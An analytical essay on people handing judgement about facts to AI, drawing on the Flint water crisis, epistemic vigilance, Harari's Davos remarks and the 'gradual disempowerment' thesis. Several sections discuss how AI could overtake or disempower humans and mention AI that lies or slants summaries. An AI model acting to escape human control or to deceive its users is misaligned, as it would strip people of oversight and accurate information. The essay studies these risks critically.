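# Delegating human judgement about what is real to self-improving AI

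## How people settle together what is real

Delegating judgement means letting another person or a machine decide whether a claim is true. People have long done this with doctors, courts and encyclopaedias, and now also do it with AI chatbots. Writers on AI disagree about whether this continues an old habit, offers a way to bring quarrelling groups back to the same facts, or gives up an ability that human societies may struggle to recover. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, makes the question more important because fewer people might then be able to check the answers. All these views assume some account of how people settle questions of fact without such machines, which they do mostly in groups and by relying on one another.

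### The water in Flint

On 25 April 2014 Flint, Michigan, stopped using treated water from Detroit and began pumping from the Flint River. A manager appointed by the governor to repair the city's finances made the decision, and nobody added the chemicals that keep lead pipes from corroding. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force, in its *Final Report* (2016), put most of the blame for what followed on the state. The same week the report came out, Concerned Pastors for Social Action and other plaintiffs set out the sequence of events in a federal court brief, which is one side's account but gives dates and test results.

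Residents soon complained that the water was discoloured and smelled foul, and some reported rashes, hair loss and vomiting. The city's water system tested for lead, but it told residents to run their taps for five minutes the night before taking a sample, which lowers the reading. Some samples were still high. In February 2015, a test at the home of resident LeeAnne Walters showed 104 parts of lead per billion, against a federal "action level" of 15. The city council voted in March to stop using river water, but the emergency manager overruled it and insisted that the water was safe. In July, the mayor drank tap water on local television, and a state official told a radio station that anyone worried about lead could relax.

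Two outside studies changed the argument. Researchers from Virginia Tech gathered more than 250 samples and found lead above 25 parts per billion in more than a tenth of them. On 24 September Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, reported that the share of Flint children with elevated lead in their blood had nearly doubled since the switch. The city issued its first lead warning the next day, and the county declared a public health emergency within about a week. The state agencies acknowledged the extent of the problem only in early October, according to Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016). Flint went back to Detroit water on 16 October. The Task Force doubted that the crisis would have come to light without persistent residents, experts willing to challenge their own leaders, and investigative reporters.

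Questions about Flint's water continued after the city accepted that it was unsafe, which took about a year and a half. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment*, a later paper, placed the rise in blood lead in the summer of 2014 within a long decline: the share of young children in Flint with elevated levels fell from 5.42% in 2011 to 1.85% in 2019. Crews have since replaced nearly all the lead pipes, but the city has taken far longer to accept that its water is safe again, and many residents still refuse to drink from the tap.

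### Why nearly all knowledge is second-hand

Dissolved lead has no colour or taste. A resident who gave up tap water in September 2015 had seen, at most, some brown water. Everything else came from other people: those who filled the bottles, the chemists who ran the instruments, the doctor, the reporters. The experts stood on the same footing, since a paediatrician has to trust the laboratory that measures the blood. Nobody has the time, the mental capacity or the equipment to master every subject, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point out, and so everyone depends on the testimony of others. (Many researchers think that this habit of learning from one another is also what gave humans their advantage over other animals.)

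Philosophers have long disagreed about whether beliefs taken from other people count as knowledge. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) traces the dispute to John Locke, who held in 1690 that other men's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. Modern reductionists, following Locke, accept testimony as knowledge only if the hearer has independent grounds for trusting it, from perception or inference. Thomas Reid answered Locke in 1764 that God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear, so trust needs no further justification. Later anti-reductionists appeal to language instead of God, arguing that words could hardly have kept stable meanings unless most people used them truthfully most of the time. Neither camp asks anyone to work everything out alone, and even epistemic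 autonomy, which means governing one's beliefs by one's own assessment of reasons, allows for reasons to trust somebody else.

### Vigilance and argument

People could not rely on testimony as heavily as they do if they believed everything they were told. Sperber and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for how people check whether a speaker is competent and honest, and whether a claim is plausible, before believing it. They compare it to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but that trust works because everyone pays some attention to everyone else, mostly without noticing.

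An experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seemed to count against this. Participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember the false sentences as true, as though the mind believes first and checks afterwards. But they could infer nothing useful from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so they had no reason to make the effort to reject the sentence. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar test in 2005 with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic belief disappeared. That seems a good reason to doubt that people are gullible by default, though it is little evidence of how well they check claims when they do.

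Listeners check both the source and the content of a claim. A useful informant has to know the facts and be willing to share them, and by the age of three children already prefer informants who have been accurate and kind. Understanding a statement also brings related beliefs to mind, so the listener can notice a contradiction. They then reject the claim if the source is weak, or correct the old belief if that is weak. The choice is harder when a trusted source contradicts a confident belief, because the listener has to revise one of the two. Flint's residents were in that position for more than a year, when officials told them the water was safe but they could see it was discoloured.

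Vigilance has known weaknesses. Even trained people find it hard to spot a liar by manner alone. Vigilance also works much better face to face than across a whole society, where people accept reputations and traditions largely because others do. Wide agreement is evidence only to the extent that people reached it independently, and they seldom check whether they did. The two Flint studies were convincing partly because one tested tap water and the other tested children's blood, so a mistake in one would not have produced the other's result.

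Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning, too, serves communication: its main function is to produce arguments that persuade vigilant listeners, and to let those listeners judge the arguments. This would explain why people look mainly for evidence that supports what they already think. On the traditional view, reasoning is for correcting one's own intuitions, but people do this badly and fail even simple logical problems. When people reason alone or with others who already agree, the one-sided search makes them overconfident and their opinions more extreme. When people disagree but want the right answer, Mercier considers it a sensible division of labour in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*, because each side finds its own best case and tests the other's, which is less work than everyone weighing everything.

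The evolutionary half of this account is disputed. *The enduring enigma of reason*, a critique in *Mind & Language*, questions whether reason is a separate module of the mind and whether its bias towards one's own side is an adaptation. The practical half requires only that the bias exists and that opposition helps to correct it, provided the parties want to get the answer right. The Task Force found that Michigan's agencies had worked to discredit the people raising the alarm, and argument alone achieves very little in that situation.

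### What everyone knows that everyone knows

A group can share a belief without being able to act on it. Common knowledge is stronger than shared belief, because it requires that everyone knows something, knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its modern form in 1969.

Denise and Carl live on the same street, and each would consider refusing to pay the water bill in protest if they learned there was lead in the water. If both refuse, the city gives in, which is worth 10 to each. If only one refuses, the city cuts off that person's water, a loss of 10. Paying is worth 0. Let p be the probability Denise assigns to Carl refusing. Refusing is then worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, to her, so it is better than paying only if she thinks Carl is more likely than not to refuse too.

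- A laboratory sends each of them a sealed letter reporting lead. Both now know, but neither has any reason to think that the other does, so both pay.
- Denise then glimpses Carl's letter through his window. She knows that he knows. He still has no idea that she does, so he will pay; she can work that out, and she pays too.
- A chemist reads out the result at a meeting with both of them in the room. No gap is left at any level, and each can now count on the other.

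They might still both pay, since paying is the safe choice for anyone who expects the other to pay. Common knowledge makes the joint step possible but doesn't guarantee it. It also explains why it mattered that residents carried bottles of discoloured water into a community meeting in January 2015, even though many of them had already complained separately. A shared reality is the set of claims that members of a group accept as true and expect one another to accept. It depends on public events like this meeting as well as on what each person privately believes.

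### Lead and money

Some facts, such as the presence of a virus, don't depend on what people believe. Flint's water contained lead while officials denied it, and would have contained lead even if every resident had believed them. Other facts exist only because people accept them. A banknote is money because people treat it as money, and a border runs where it does because states and travellers act as if it does. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle calls the first kind "brute" facts and the second "institutional" facts. He gives institutional facts the formula "X counts as Y in context C". For example, this piece of paper counts as ten dollars in the United States.

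Brute and institutional facts are often mixed together. The amount of lead in a glass of water is a brute fact. The action level of 15 parts per billion is an institutional one. The federal regulator chose it as a sign that a city's corrosion treatment was working, so it does not mark the point where harm begins, and the plaintiffs maintained that no level of lead in drinking water is safe. The county's public health emergency is another institutional fact, which came into being when the county board declared it.

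Delegating judgement to AI has different consequences for physical and institutional facts. If a chatbot denies that a virus spreads through the air and everybody believes it, the virus spreads as before, and the illness eventually exposes the mistake. But if millions of people ask one system whether a new currency is good, hear that it is, and start accepting it, the currency becomes good, partly because of the system's answer. A single person can still be wrong about an institutional fact, for instance by trying to pay with a withdrawn note. However, the fact consists of the group's acceptance, so when a machine shapes that acceptance, there is nothing independent to test its answers against.

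### Institutions that turn disagreement into knowledge

Most disputes are too large for a town meeting. In *The Constitution of Knowledge*, the journalist Jonathan Rauch (2018) compares the system modern societies use for them to a funnel. Anyone may put any idea in at the wide end, and millions of people do. Others then hunt for errors, and the few ideas that survive come out at the narrow end, into textbooks, court judgments and front pages, where they stand until somebody debunks them. Rauch also compares the system to a political constitution, with peer review and replication as its checks and balances. He thinks the power to decide should belong to "no one in particular". Members can disagree about the facts as long as they agree on how to test a claim and who does the testing.

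The book that followed, which opens with the chapter *A Terrible Statement Unless He Gets Away with It* (2021), gives two rules for settling together what is real: no one has the final say, and no one has personal authority. The Washington Examiner's review of the book, *How to seek truth*, illustrates the second rule with Linus Pauling, whose Nobel Prize in chemistry did not exempt his wild claims about vitamin C from scrutiny.

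Scientists apply the rules through laboratory discussion, conferences and peer review. Courts apply them through evidence, the questioning of witnesses and debate between the parties. Rauch gives an example from journalism in 2017, when CNN retracted a story linking an associate of President Trump to a Russian hedge fund and forced out the journalists responsible. The president took the retraction as proof that the network was fake, but Rauch sees it as a sign that the network could still correct itself.

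Rauch may give the institutions too much credit, although he concedes that it is reasonable to worry about political bias in the press and scientific results that fail to replicate. Sperber and colleagues add that some institutions of vigilance exist to protect a dogma, and that an author's reputation too often sways peer review. In Flint, the body with the legal duty to test the water issued false reassurances. The Task Force connected this with the emergency law, which had replaced elected decision-makers and so removed the checks on them. Rauch's system can survive a bad institution as long as outsiders can test its claims and somebody has to listen to them.

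### Handing over a task and handing over a judgement

In a sense, then, people delegated their judgement long before computers, but delegating judgement is different from delegating a task. Someone who uses a calculator to average a column of lead readings delegates only the arithmetic. They still have to judge whether to believe the readings, given that residents had flushed their taps the night before. Delegating that judgement would mean letting someone or something else make it, and believing the result.

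Flint later supplied a good example of the milder sort. From 2016 the city used a machine-learning model to predict which houses had lead pipes, and crews checked the predictions by digging. About 80% of the excavations guided by the model found lead pipes. In 2018 a new contractor dropped the model, and the rate fell to 15%, though some of the fall would probably have come anyway because earlier crews had gone to the most likely houses first.

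Search engines do some of the judging of sources for people. Sperber and colleagues observed in 2010 that people already used Google to assess sources as well as to find them, since a high rank suggests that a page is reliable. But the reader still had to open the page and could doubt what it said. A chatbot gives the answer itself, often after sifting and weighing the evidence. Even summarising a text involves judging which claims to leave out.

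The use of AI in this way is easiest to measure for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. However, Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports no rise in Britain or the United States. News is a small part of what people ask AI about. Across six markets, weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

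Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 34% want summaries. 33% ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, which directly delegates judgement to it. This group is about 3% of everyone surveyed. News from chatbots is trusted by 44% of users and 17% of non-users. For comparison, 37% of all respondents trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure in ten years.

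Some users still check what chatbots tell them. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That is a little under half of users, though people tend to overstate such habits. Those who click through from a chatbot are more likely than those who come from search or social media to say they want to verify the story. Asking a chatbot whether a source is reliable ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low.

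## The argument that AI takes over what gave humans their advantage

Some writers think that handing judgement to machines endangers the abilities that made humans the dominant species. Nobody seems to have made the argument exactly as it appears below, though the historian Yuval Noah Harari comes close and others supply what he leaves out.

1. Humans came out ahead of other animals because they learn from one another, cooperate through language and work out together what is true.
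2. Earlier technology either replaced muscle or extended these faculties, and people still had to exercise them.
3. AI exercises the faculties itself, and increasingly does so better than people.
4. Whoever exercises the faculties steers what comes out of them, including what a society believes.
5. So humans lose their advantage, and with it their hold on what counts as real.

Good evidence supports much of the first premise. The argument is most likely to fail at the fourth, because doing a piece of work is different from controlling the result.

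### What small children do better than apes

Sir John Franklin's crew sailed for the Arctic in 1845 on the best-equipped expedition in British polar history, and all of them died there, although foragers had lived in the region for almost a thousand years. *Cultural Evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues, compares this with the expedition of Burke and Wills, who died in the Australian outback despite long preparation. The explorers were presumably as intelligent as the local people, but nobody had taught them how to hunt or find water there, and they couldn't work it out in time.

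*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) concludes that no human is nearly clever enough to learn alone everything needed to survive in even one habitat. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) attributes invention to many people learning from one another rather than to a talented few. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich also credits these "collective brains", rather than innate intelligence, with the spread of humans, who are almost helpless alone.

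*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested a version of this idea by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Children of that age can talk but have had no schooling. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have beaten the apes by a similar margin on every task. If the human speciality is learning from others, they should have done better only on the social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

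| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The percentages need careful interpretation because guessing alone gets a third or half of the answers right on some tasks. Humans also designed and ran the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage, although Herrmann and colleagues found no sign in earlier studies that apes do better on the social tasks with a partner of their own species. The children also did better at some tasks about hidden causes, such as using a noise to locate a reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore mention another possible explanation, that humans are special in understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

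Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, later gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. A test that barely separates baboons from chimpanzees could easily miss a difference between chimpanzees and children, so the tie on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. The gap in copying, 86% against 10%, is much harder to attribute to the test.

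The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who worked on the ape study, thinks the underlying ability is "shared intentionality", which means being able to have a goal or plan together with someone else. Tomasello (2007), writing with Malinda Carpenter, contrasts this with the idea that humans just have more individual brainpower. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (Tomasello, 2022) describes an experiment much like Denise and Carl's problem with the water bill. Two chimpanzees were each eating raisins when bananas appeared some metres away. Getting the bananas took both chimpanzees, and each had to give up its raisins to try. When they could see each other, one usually set off and the other followed. With a barrier between them, they succeeded less often, and they never called or gestured to each other before setting off, though children in the same situation often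 did.

In another experiment, a child or chimpanzee came into a room where a person was watching a video. As the video started, the person either looked at the newcomer or didn't. Children later chose to be closer to a person who had looked at them, but the look made no difference to the chimpanzees. The look let both viewers know that they were watching together. This is the simplest form of common knowledge, and children seem to want it for its own sake.

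Other researchers see more of this in apes than Tomasello does. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group of chimpanzees whose separate discoveries combined into a new technique, which the others then picked up. The human advantage may therefore be partly a matter of degree.

These experiments are about learning and coordination, but the first premise also includes working out together what is true. In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) connect the two by arguing that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". That seems plausible, because a group that copies everything also copies its mistakes and needs a way to drop them. But their argument rests on history and theory, and the evidence from children and apes doesn't bear on it directly.

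### Darwin, the printing press and the chatbot

The second premise is that earlier technology left these faculties to people. *A World Unobserved*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, illustrates this with Charles Darwin. Darwin spent five years on the *Beagle* looking at finches and rocks, and published *The Origin of Species* in 1859 after another twenty years of work. Printing presses spread the book across Europe within months. Thomas Huxley and Bishop Wilberforce argued about it in public, and scientists tested it over decades. On this account, people generated the knowledge and people judged it, while technology only carried it from one group to the other. Radio, television and the internet carried it faster. AI is different because it both produces text that looks like findings and summarises and weighs that text for the reader.

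This argument slightly oversimplifies the change, because people already relied on tools to judge what is real. Instruments measured the lead in Flint's water, and search engines helped people judge sources long before chatbots. But chemists and readers still decided whether to trust the measurements and web pages. Now someone could ask one AI system to write a report on the water, another to summarise it and a third to check the summary, without anyone having examined the water.

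The essay accepts that handing over arithmetic, memory and even navigation can be progress, and Cosmos is not much concerned that someone who always uses GPS loses the ability to find their way. It treats judgement as different in kind, and defines it as the capacity to stand behind a conclusion and revise it when the evidence changes. People show they have handed over their judgement when they adopt a conclusion from a summary and later can't explain what would change their mind.

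By that standard, though, most people handed over their judgement long ago, and reasonably, since nearly everything they know is second-hand. The essay's better point is that the chain of people between a fact and a believer used to include someone who had handled something other than text. The essay cites a test in which chatbots given invented medical terms, including "Casper-Lew Syndrome", repeated or elaborated on the error in 83% of cases. A doctor in the chain might have noticed that no patient ever had the disease. If readers instead put the chatbots' answers online and developers train the next model on them, that model can repeat the mistake, which will then look better established.

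### Words and cheap thinking

Harari defended the third premise, that AI now exercises the faculties itself, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he began by distinguishing agents from tools. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or kill someone, but Harari described AI as a knife that can decide for itself. He said it can also invent new kinds of knives and has learned to lie.

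Harari argued that humans took over the world because they learned to use words to get millions of strangers to cooperate. "This was our superpower," he said, and until a few years ago nothing else on earth had it. He said that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people, so it will take over anything made of words. His examples were law, books and religions that give a text the highest authority. No human can remember every word in every Jewish book, but AI easily can. Every word in people's minds used to come from another human, but he said that most would soon come from machines.

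That last prediction matters most for shared reality. It may come true, but for news that is still some way off. Harari's argument also depends heavily on its "if" clause. Later in the same conversation he said that humans still think better for the moment, which suggests that he too counts more than word order as thinking. The best writers have also seldom ruled their countries. Words get strangers to cooperate when the strangers trust the speaker or expect everyone else to go along. An AI system would need to be trusted as well as eloquent, though people may well trust it.

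The neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who chaired the session, suggested that people might go on valuing human thought as they value human runners, even though cars are faster. Harari answered with the example of choosing between a financial adviser who is a woman with a life story and an AI that has no life story but gives better advice. Most people would probably choose the AI, because they consult an adviser to get a decision right, whereas they watch the Olympics for pleasure.

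Grace (2026), in *AI*, a post on the AI Impacts blog, separates abundant machine thinking from independent machine agents, which Harari treats as one development. Until recently, all useful mental work came from human brains, so it was expensive and slow to increase. AI makes it an industrial product, a change Grace compares to the move from gathering wild plants to farming.

The change also affects how thinking is distributed. Everyone is born with one brain and keeps some of its work for their own purposes, even if they sell the rest. Grace says a chief executive might command a million times as much thinking as one brain provides. Even that is only about one eight-thousandth of what all the world's brains provide, so a large share stays with ordinary people, who use it partly to follow politics and look after their own interests. Professional spin is already hard to see through, and it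 would be much harder if the people producing it could buy almost unlimited thinking.

The other difference Grace describes is "new guys", her term for beings that have their own goals and act on them. Until now, the only significant way for people to create such beings was to have children, who arrived slowly and were much like their parents. Companies can make AI agents in huge numbers, and nobody knows what those agents would do if they were free to choose. Grace doubts that either difference would cause human extinction on its own, and she thinks a vast supply of cheap thinking would be "actively great". She worries about both differences occurring together, because the new agents would then probably have most of the new thinking.

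### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest defence of the fourth premise, that control goes to whoever does the thinking. The paper does not assume that any AI wants power.

The argument gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well. The first is that people control them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems cannot run without people, which is easier to overlook because it has always been true. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so its rulers have some reason to keep the population healthy, educated and fairly cooperative. A company needs workers. An idea needs people to hold it and pass it on, so ideas that ruin their believers tend not to last.

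AI could remove this second reason, one area at a time.

- **The economy.** People whose work nobody needs earn less, so they also have less say as customers over what companies make.
- **The state.** A government that taxes AI companies and runs on AI officials can afford to ignore its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to rentier states, which live off oil or other resources and have less need of their citizens' consent.
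- **Culture.** If machines write, select and spread most of what people read, ideas can thrive without doing their readers any good.

Deliberate control then weakens too. People can still vote, but a government gives in to voters partly because they could otherwise strike, refuse to pay tax or refuse to carry out orders. Those threats no longer work once AI does the work instead of people.

Competition is enough to bring this about, even if nobody wants it. Suppose two insurers employ people to review claims, at a cost of $30 a claim. One switches to an AI that does it for $1 and cuts its prices. The other has to follow or lose its customers, even if both boards would rather have kept the reviewers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add in *Position*, the conference version of the paper, that the changes may reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which in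 turn shape the economy. People would normally use politics to correct an economy that no longer served them, but politics would be failing at the same time, so the researchers expect the loss to be effectively irreversible. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, stresses that this could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from scheming against people.

Flint shows why human participation matters for facts as well as for money. The emergency law had taken away deliberate control, but universities and hospitals were still staffed by people, some of whom looked at the figures and objected. A city whose water tests, health records and news reports all pass through automated systems might be better informed than Flint was, but it would have fewer people in a position to notice a problem and refuse to keep quiet about it.

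Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes matters worse. People watch what is happening to them, disagree about it and organise, and the account leaves little room for that. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through. Expectations can also change the outcome, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Widespread fear of losing control to AI might lead people to resist and so prevent it.

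Jedlička is right that the outcome is not inevitable, but the story of the insurers limits this objection. Each insurer delegates to AI only because the other has or might. Stopping both takes a law, and passing one takes citizens who still have political weight and broadly agree on what is happening. Resistance is therefore likely to work better early than later, when people have less to bargain with.

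### Doing the work and controlling the result

Exercising a faculty does not always mean controlling the result. An interpreter at peace talks translates everything the two delegations say to each other, but the delegations decide whether to make peace. The interpreter could slant some sentences, but others in the room may speak both languages, and either side can hire somebody else.

Harari's own example helps show what else a takeover requires. In a story he calls part myth and part history, King Vortigern of the Britons brought in Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it. Many other mercenaries have taken their pay and gone home, but these had aims of their own, and the Britons could not do the fighting without them. An AI that has no aims and is easy to replace is more like the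 interpreter.

Like an interpreter, an AI can still have a great deal of influence without saying anything false. Suppose five studies found a food additive safe and five found it unsafe. A summary with room for three studies could include only those from one side and describe each accurately. An AI that has learned to prefer studies with confident wording might do this by accident. A reader can't detect the slant from the summary alone, but can by looking up the other seven studies.

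This influence is greatest over institutional facts, such as the standing of a currency or an unwritten rule of politics, because an answer about them helps to create the fact. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for these facts.

The premise also claims more than the conclusion needs. It implies that somebody steers, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* people can lose control without anyone else gaining it. It would be easier to defend the weaker claim that people no longer steer what a faculty produces when they don't exercise it, don't check the results and can't take it back. This claim is about how people use AI rather than the nature of AI. It also allows people to delegate a lot and remain in charge, provided they can still check the work and take it back.

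### Being overtaken and losing a skill

The argument's conclusion conflates losing a skill with losing power to a rival. The chimpanzees in the sanctuaries had kept their skills. Herrmann and colleagues found them as good as human toddlers with space and quantities, and better at using a stick. They lived in sanctuaries because humans had overtaken their species and now decide what happens to it. A driver who can't get home without GPS has lost a skill, but no rival has overtaken that driver, and nobody gains power if the satellites fail.

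AI can overtake people only if it is better than they are at the faculties that matter and this superiority brings control. This could happen even if people kept thinking. A nation whose citizens all regularly practised critical reasoning could still lose to a company, a foreign government or a population of AI agents that could do far more thinking.

People could lose their judgement about what is real by relying on a chatbot and no longer practising, even if the chatbot were mediocre and fully under human control. This assumes that judgement fades without practice, which the numbered argument doesn't state. The effect of GPS on navigation skills makes the assumption plausible, but an analogy is weak evidence.

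Both losses matter so much only if the first premise is right about where the human advantage came from. Neither strictly depends on the premise about earlier technology, which mainly answers the objection that people have raised such alarms before, as Plato did about writing.

Tracey had noticed students relying too much on ChatGPT and asked Harari how universities could keep people thinking. Harari agreed that people need critical thinking for now, but turned to a future in which AI has built a financial system that no human can understand. People would then be like horses, Harari said, which can see someone hand over gold coins for them but can't grasp what money is. This was a different problem from the one Tracey had raised. Writing more essays by hand might help students keep their ability to think, but no amount of practice would let people understand a system beyond human ability.

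The two losses need different remedies. Schools can counter a loss of skill by setting work without AI, and professions can require their members to keep practising. To protect themselves against being overtaken, people need ways to limit what AI systems may do, to check them, and to keep a say in decisions that does not depend on being useful. Each improvement in an honest, always available chatbot makes a lost skill matter less, just as few people suffer from being unable to make fire. But the same improvement widens the gap between people and a potential rival, and recursive self-improvement could widen it quickly.

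People can recover a lost skill as long as somebody still has it and can teach it. People who lived near Franklin's expedition had knowledge that would have saved his men. But if Boyd and colleagues are right, no single generation is clever enough to rebuild from nothing what many generations have built up. That applies to the habits of a good laboratory or court as much as to hunting seals. If AI overtakes people, that may be even harder to undo, because undoing it would require the consent of whoever had gained control or, if nobody had, a way to make institutions need people again.

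## The reply that AI continues a long line of tools and institutions

Many philosophers and social scientists reject the contrast that Harari and the Cosmos Institute draw between AI and everything before it. They reply that people have always done some of their thinking with things outside their heads, and have for centuries left important judgements to systems that nobody fully understands. If they are right, the second premise of the takeover argument is wrong, because earlier tools and institutions also affected human faculties.

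### Writing and long division

One of the oldest recorded complaints about a technology for thinking comes from Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC. Socrates tells of Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented letters and promises King Thamus that they will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that people who trust in written marks will stop practising their memory, and will seem to know many things while knowing very little. He adds that Theuth is too fond of his invention to judge whether it will help or harm the people who use it. Socrates then complains that a text looks alive but can't answer questions. He says it repeats the same words to everyone and needs its author to defend it.

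Thamus was probably right that writing would weaken memory. Few people today can recite a long epic, as performers in societies without writing did for a living. But writing also let readers compare two statements and notice that they conflict, and learn from people who had died centuries earlier. We know of Thamus's warning only because Plato wrote it down. Dated documents and test results let the plaintiffs in Flint reconstruct events month by month, which nobody could have done from memory.

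Socrates's complaint doesn't apply to chatbots, because they answer questions and adapt their words to the person asking. Thamus's complaint applies more strongly to chatbots than to books, because the reader of a book still has to work out what it means for the question at hand. When Phaedrus protests that Socrates has made the story up, Socrates replies that people once listened to an oak or a rock as long as it spoke the truth, whereas Phaedrus wants to know who is speaking. This is good advice when people can tell whether a claim is true, but often they can't, which is why epistemic vigilance includes checking the speaker as well as the claim.

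The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead drew a more hopeful lesson from Arabic numerals in *Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). Before they reached Europe, he wrote, dividing one whole number by another took the highest mathematical ability. He thought nothing in the modern world would have astonished a Greek mathematician more than learning that a large share of the population could do it. To divide 1,728 by 12, a pupil works from left to right: 12 goes into 17 once with 5 left over, into 52 four times with 4 left over, and into 48 exactly four times, which gives 144. The pupil needs only small multiplications and a rule about where to write the digits. There is no procedure this simple for dividing the same numbers in Roman numerals, MDCCXXVIII and XII.

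Whitehead concluded that civilisation advances by adding to the "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He compared thinking to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments. This is a good argument for delegating tasks, but a much weaker one for delegating judgement. Long division follows a fixed rule, and a pupil can check the answer by multiplying. Deciding whether Flint's officials were telling the truth followed no such rule, and it looks like one of the decisive moments for which Whitehead wanted to save thinking.

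### Otto's notebook

The linguist Stephen Levinson (2023) describes culture as a stock of tools, some of which amplify the body, like hammers, and others the mind, like slide rules. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) make the stronger claim that some of these tools are literally parts of the mind.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often turn a shape on the screen to see whether it will fit, not only to put it in place. Turning the shape in one's head would count as thinking, so Clark and Chalmers argue that turning it on the screen for the same purpose should count too.

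Their best-known example extends this from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. A thief could take the notebook, but drinking could also make Inga forget. If Otto had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone there instead, though nothing inside his head would have been different, so part of his belief is in the notebook.

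Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear, though they consider the last one debatable. A chatbot has some of these features.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without consulting it | Yes | Only for heavy users |
| The information is easy to reach | Yes | Yes, unless the service fails |
| The person believes it automatically | Yes | Only for some users |
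| The person accepted the information at an earlier time | Yes, and then wrote it down | Rarely, since most answers are new to the user |

On this test, a chatbot's answer to a new question is not yet part of anybody's mind, though its record of what a user said last month might be. Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the internet would probably fail the test too, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting. Many more people probably fit that description now.

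Clark applied the idea to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that include non-biological parts. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, he said he expects people to get used to extending their minds with personalised AI, provided the outside information is properly integrated with what the brain knows. But he told New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading", and he worries about what happens to people who depend on online services when those services fail.

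Automatic belief is the most troubling of the four features. It is reasonable for Otto because he wrote the entries himself. But a chatbot is an outside source, and a user who believes it automatically has stopped checking it. So the more fully the chatbot becomes part of the user's mind, the less the user's vigilance protects them.

Clark and Chalmers also ask, without answering, whether Otto would believe something that another person had written in his notebook. With chatbots, such outside changes are routine. The owner can replace the model or change the hidden instructions that accompany every question, and users may never notice. Suppose Otto uses a chatbot as his memory and asks it which museum to visit, just after the company has started to favour museums that pay it. The answer will then partly serve the company's interests, and the same change will affect every other user at once.

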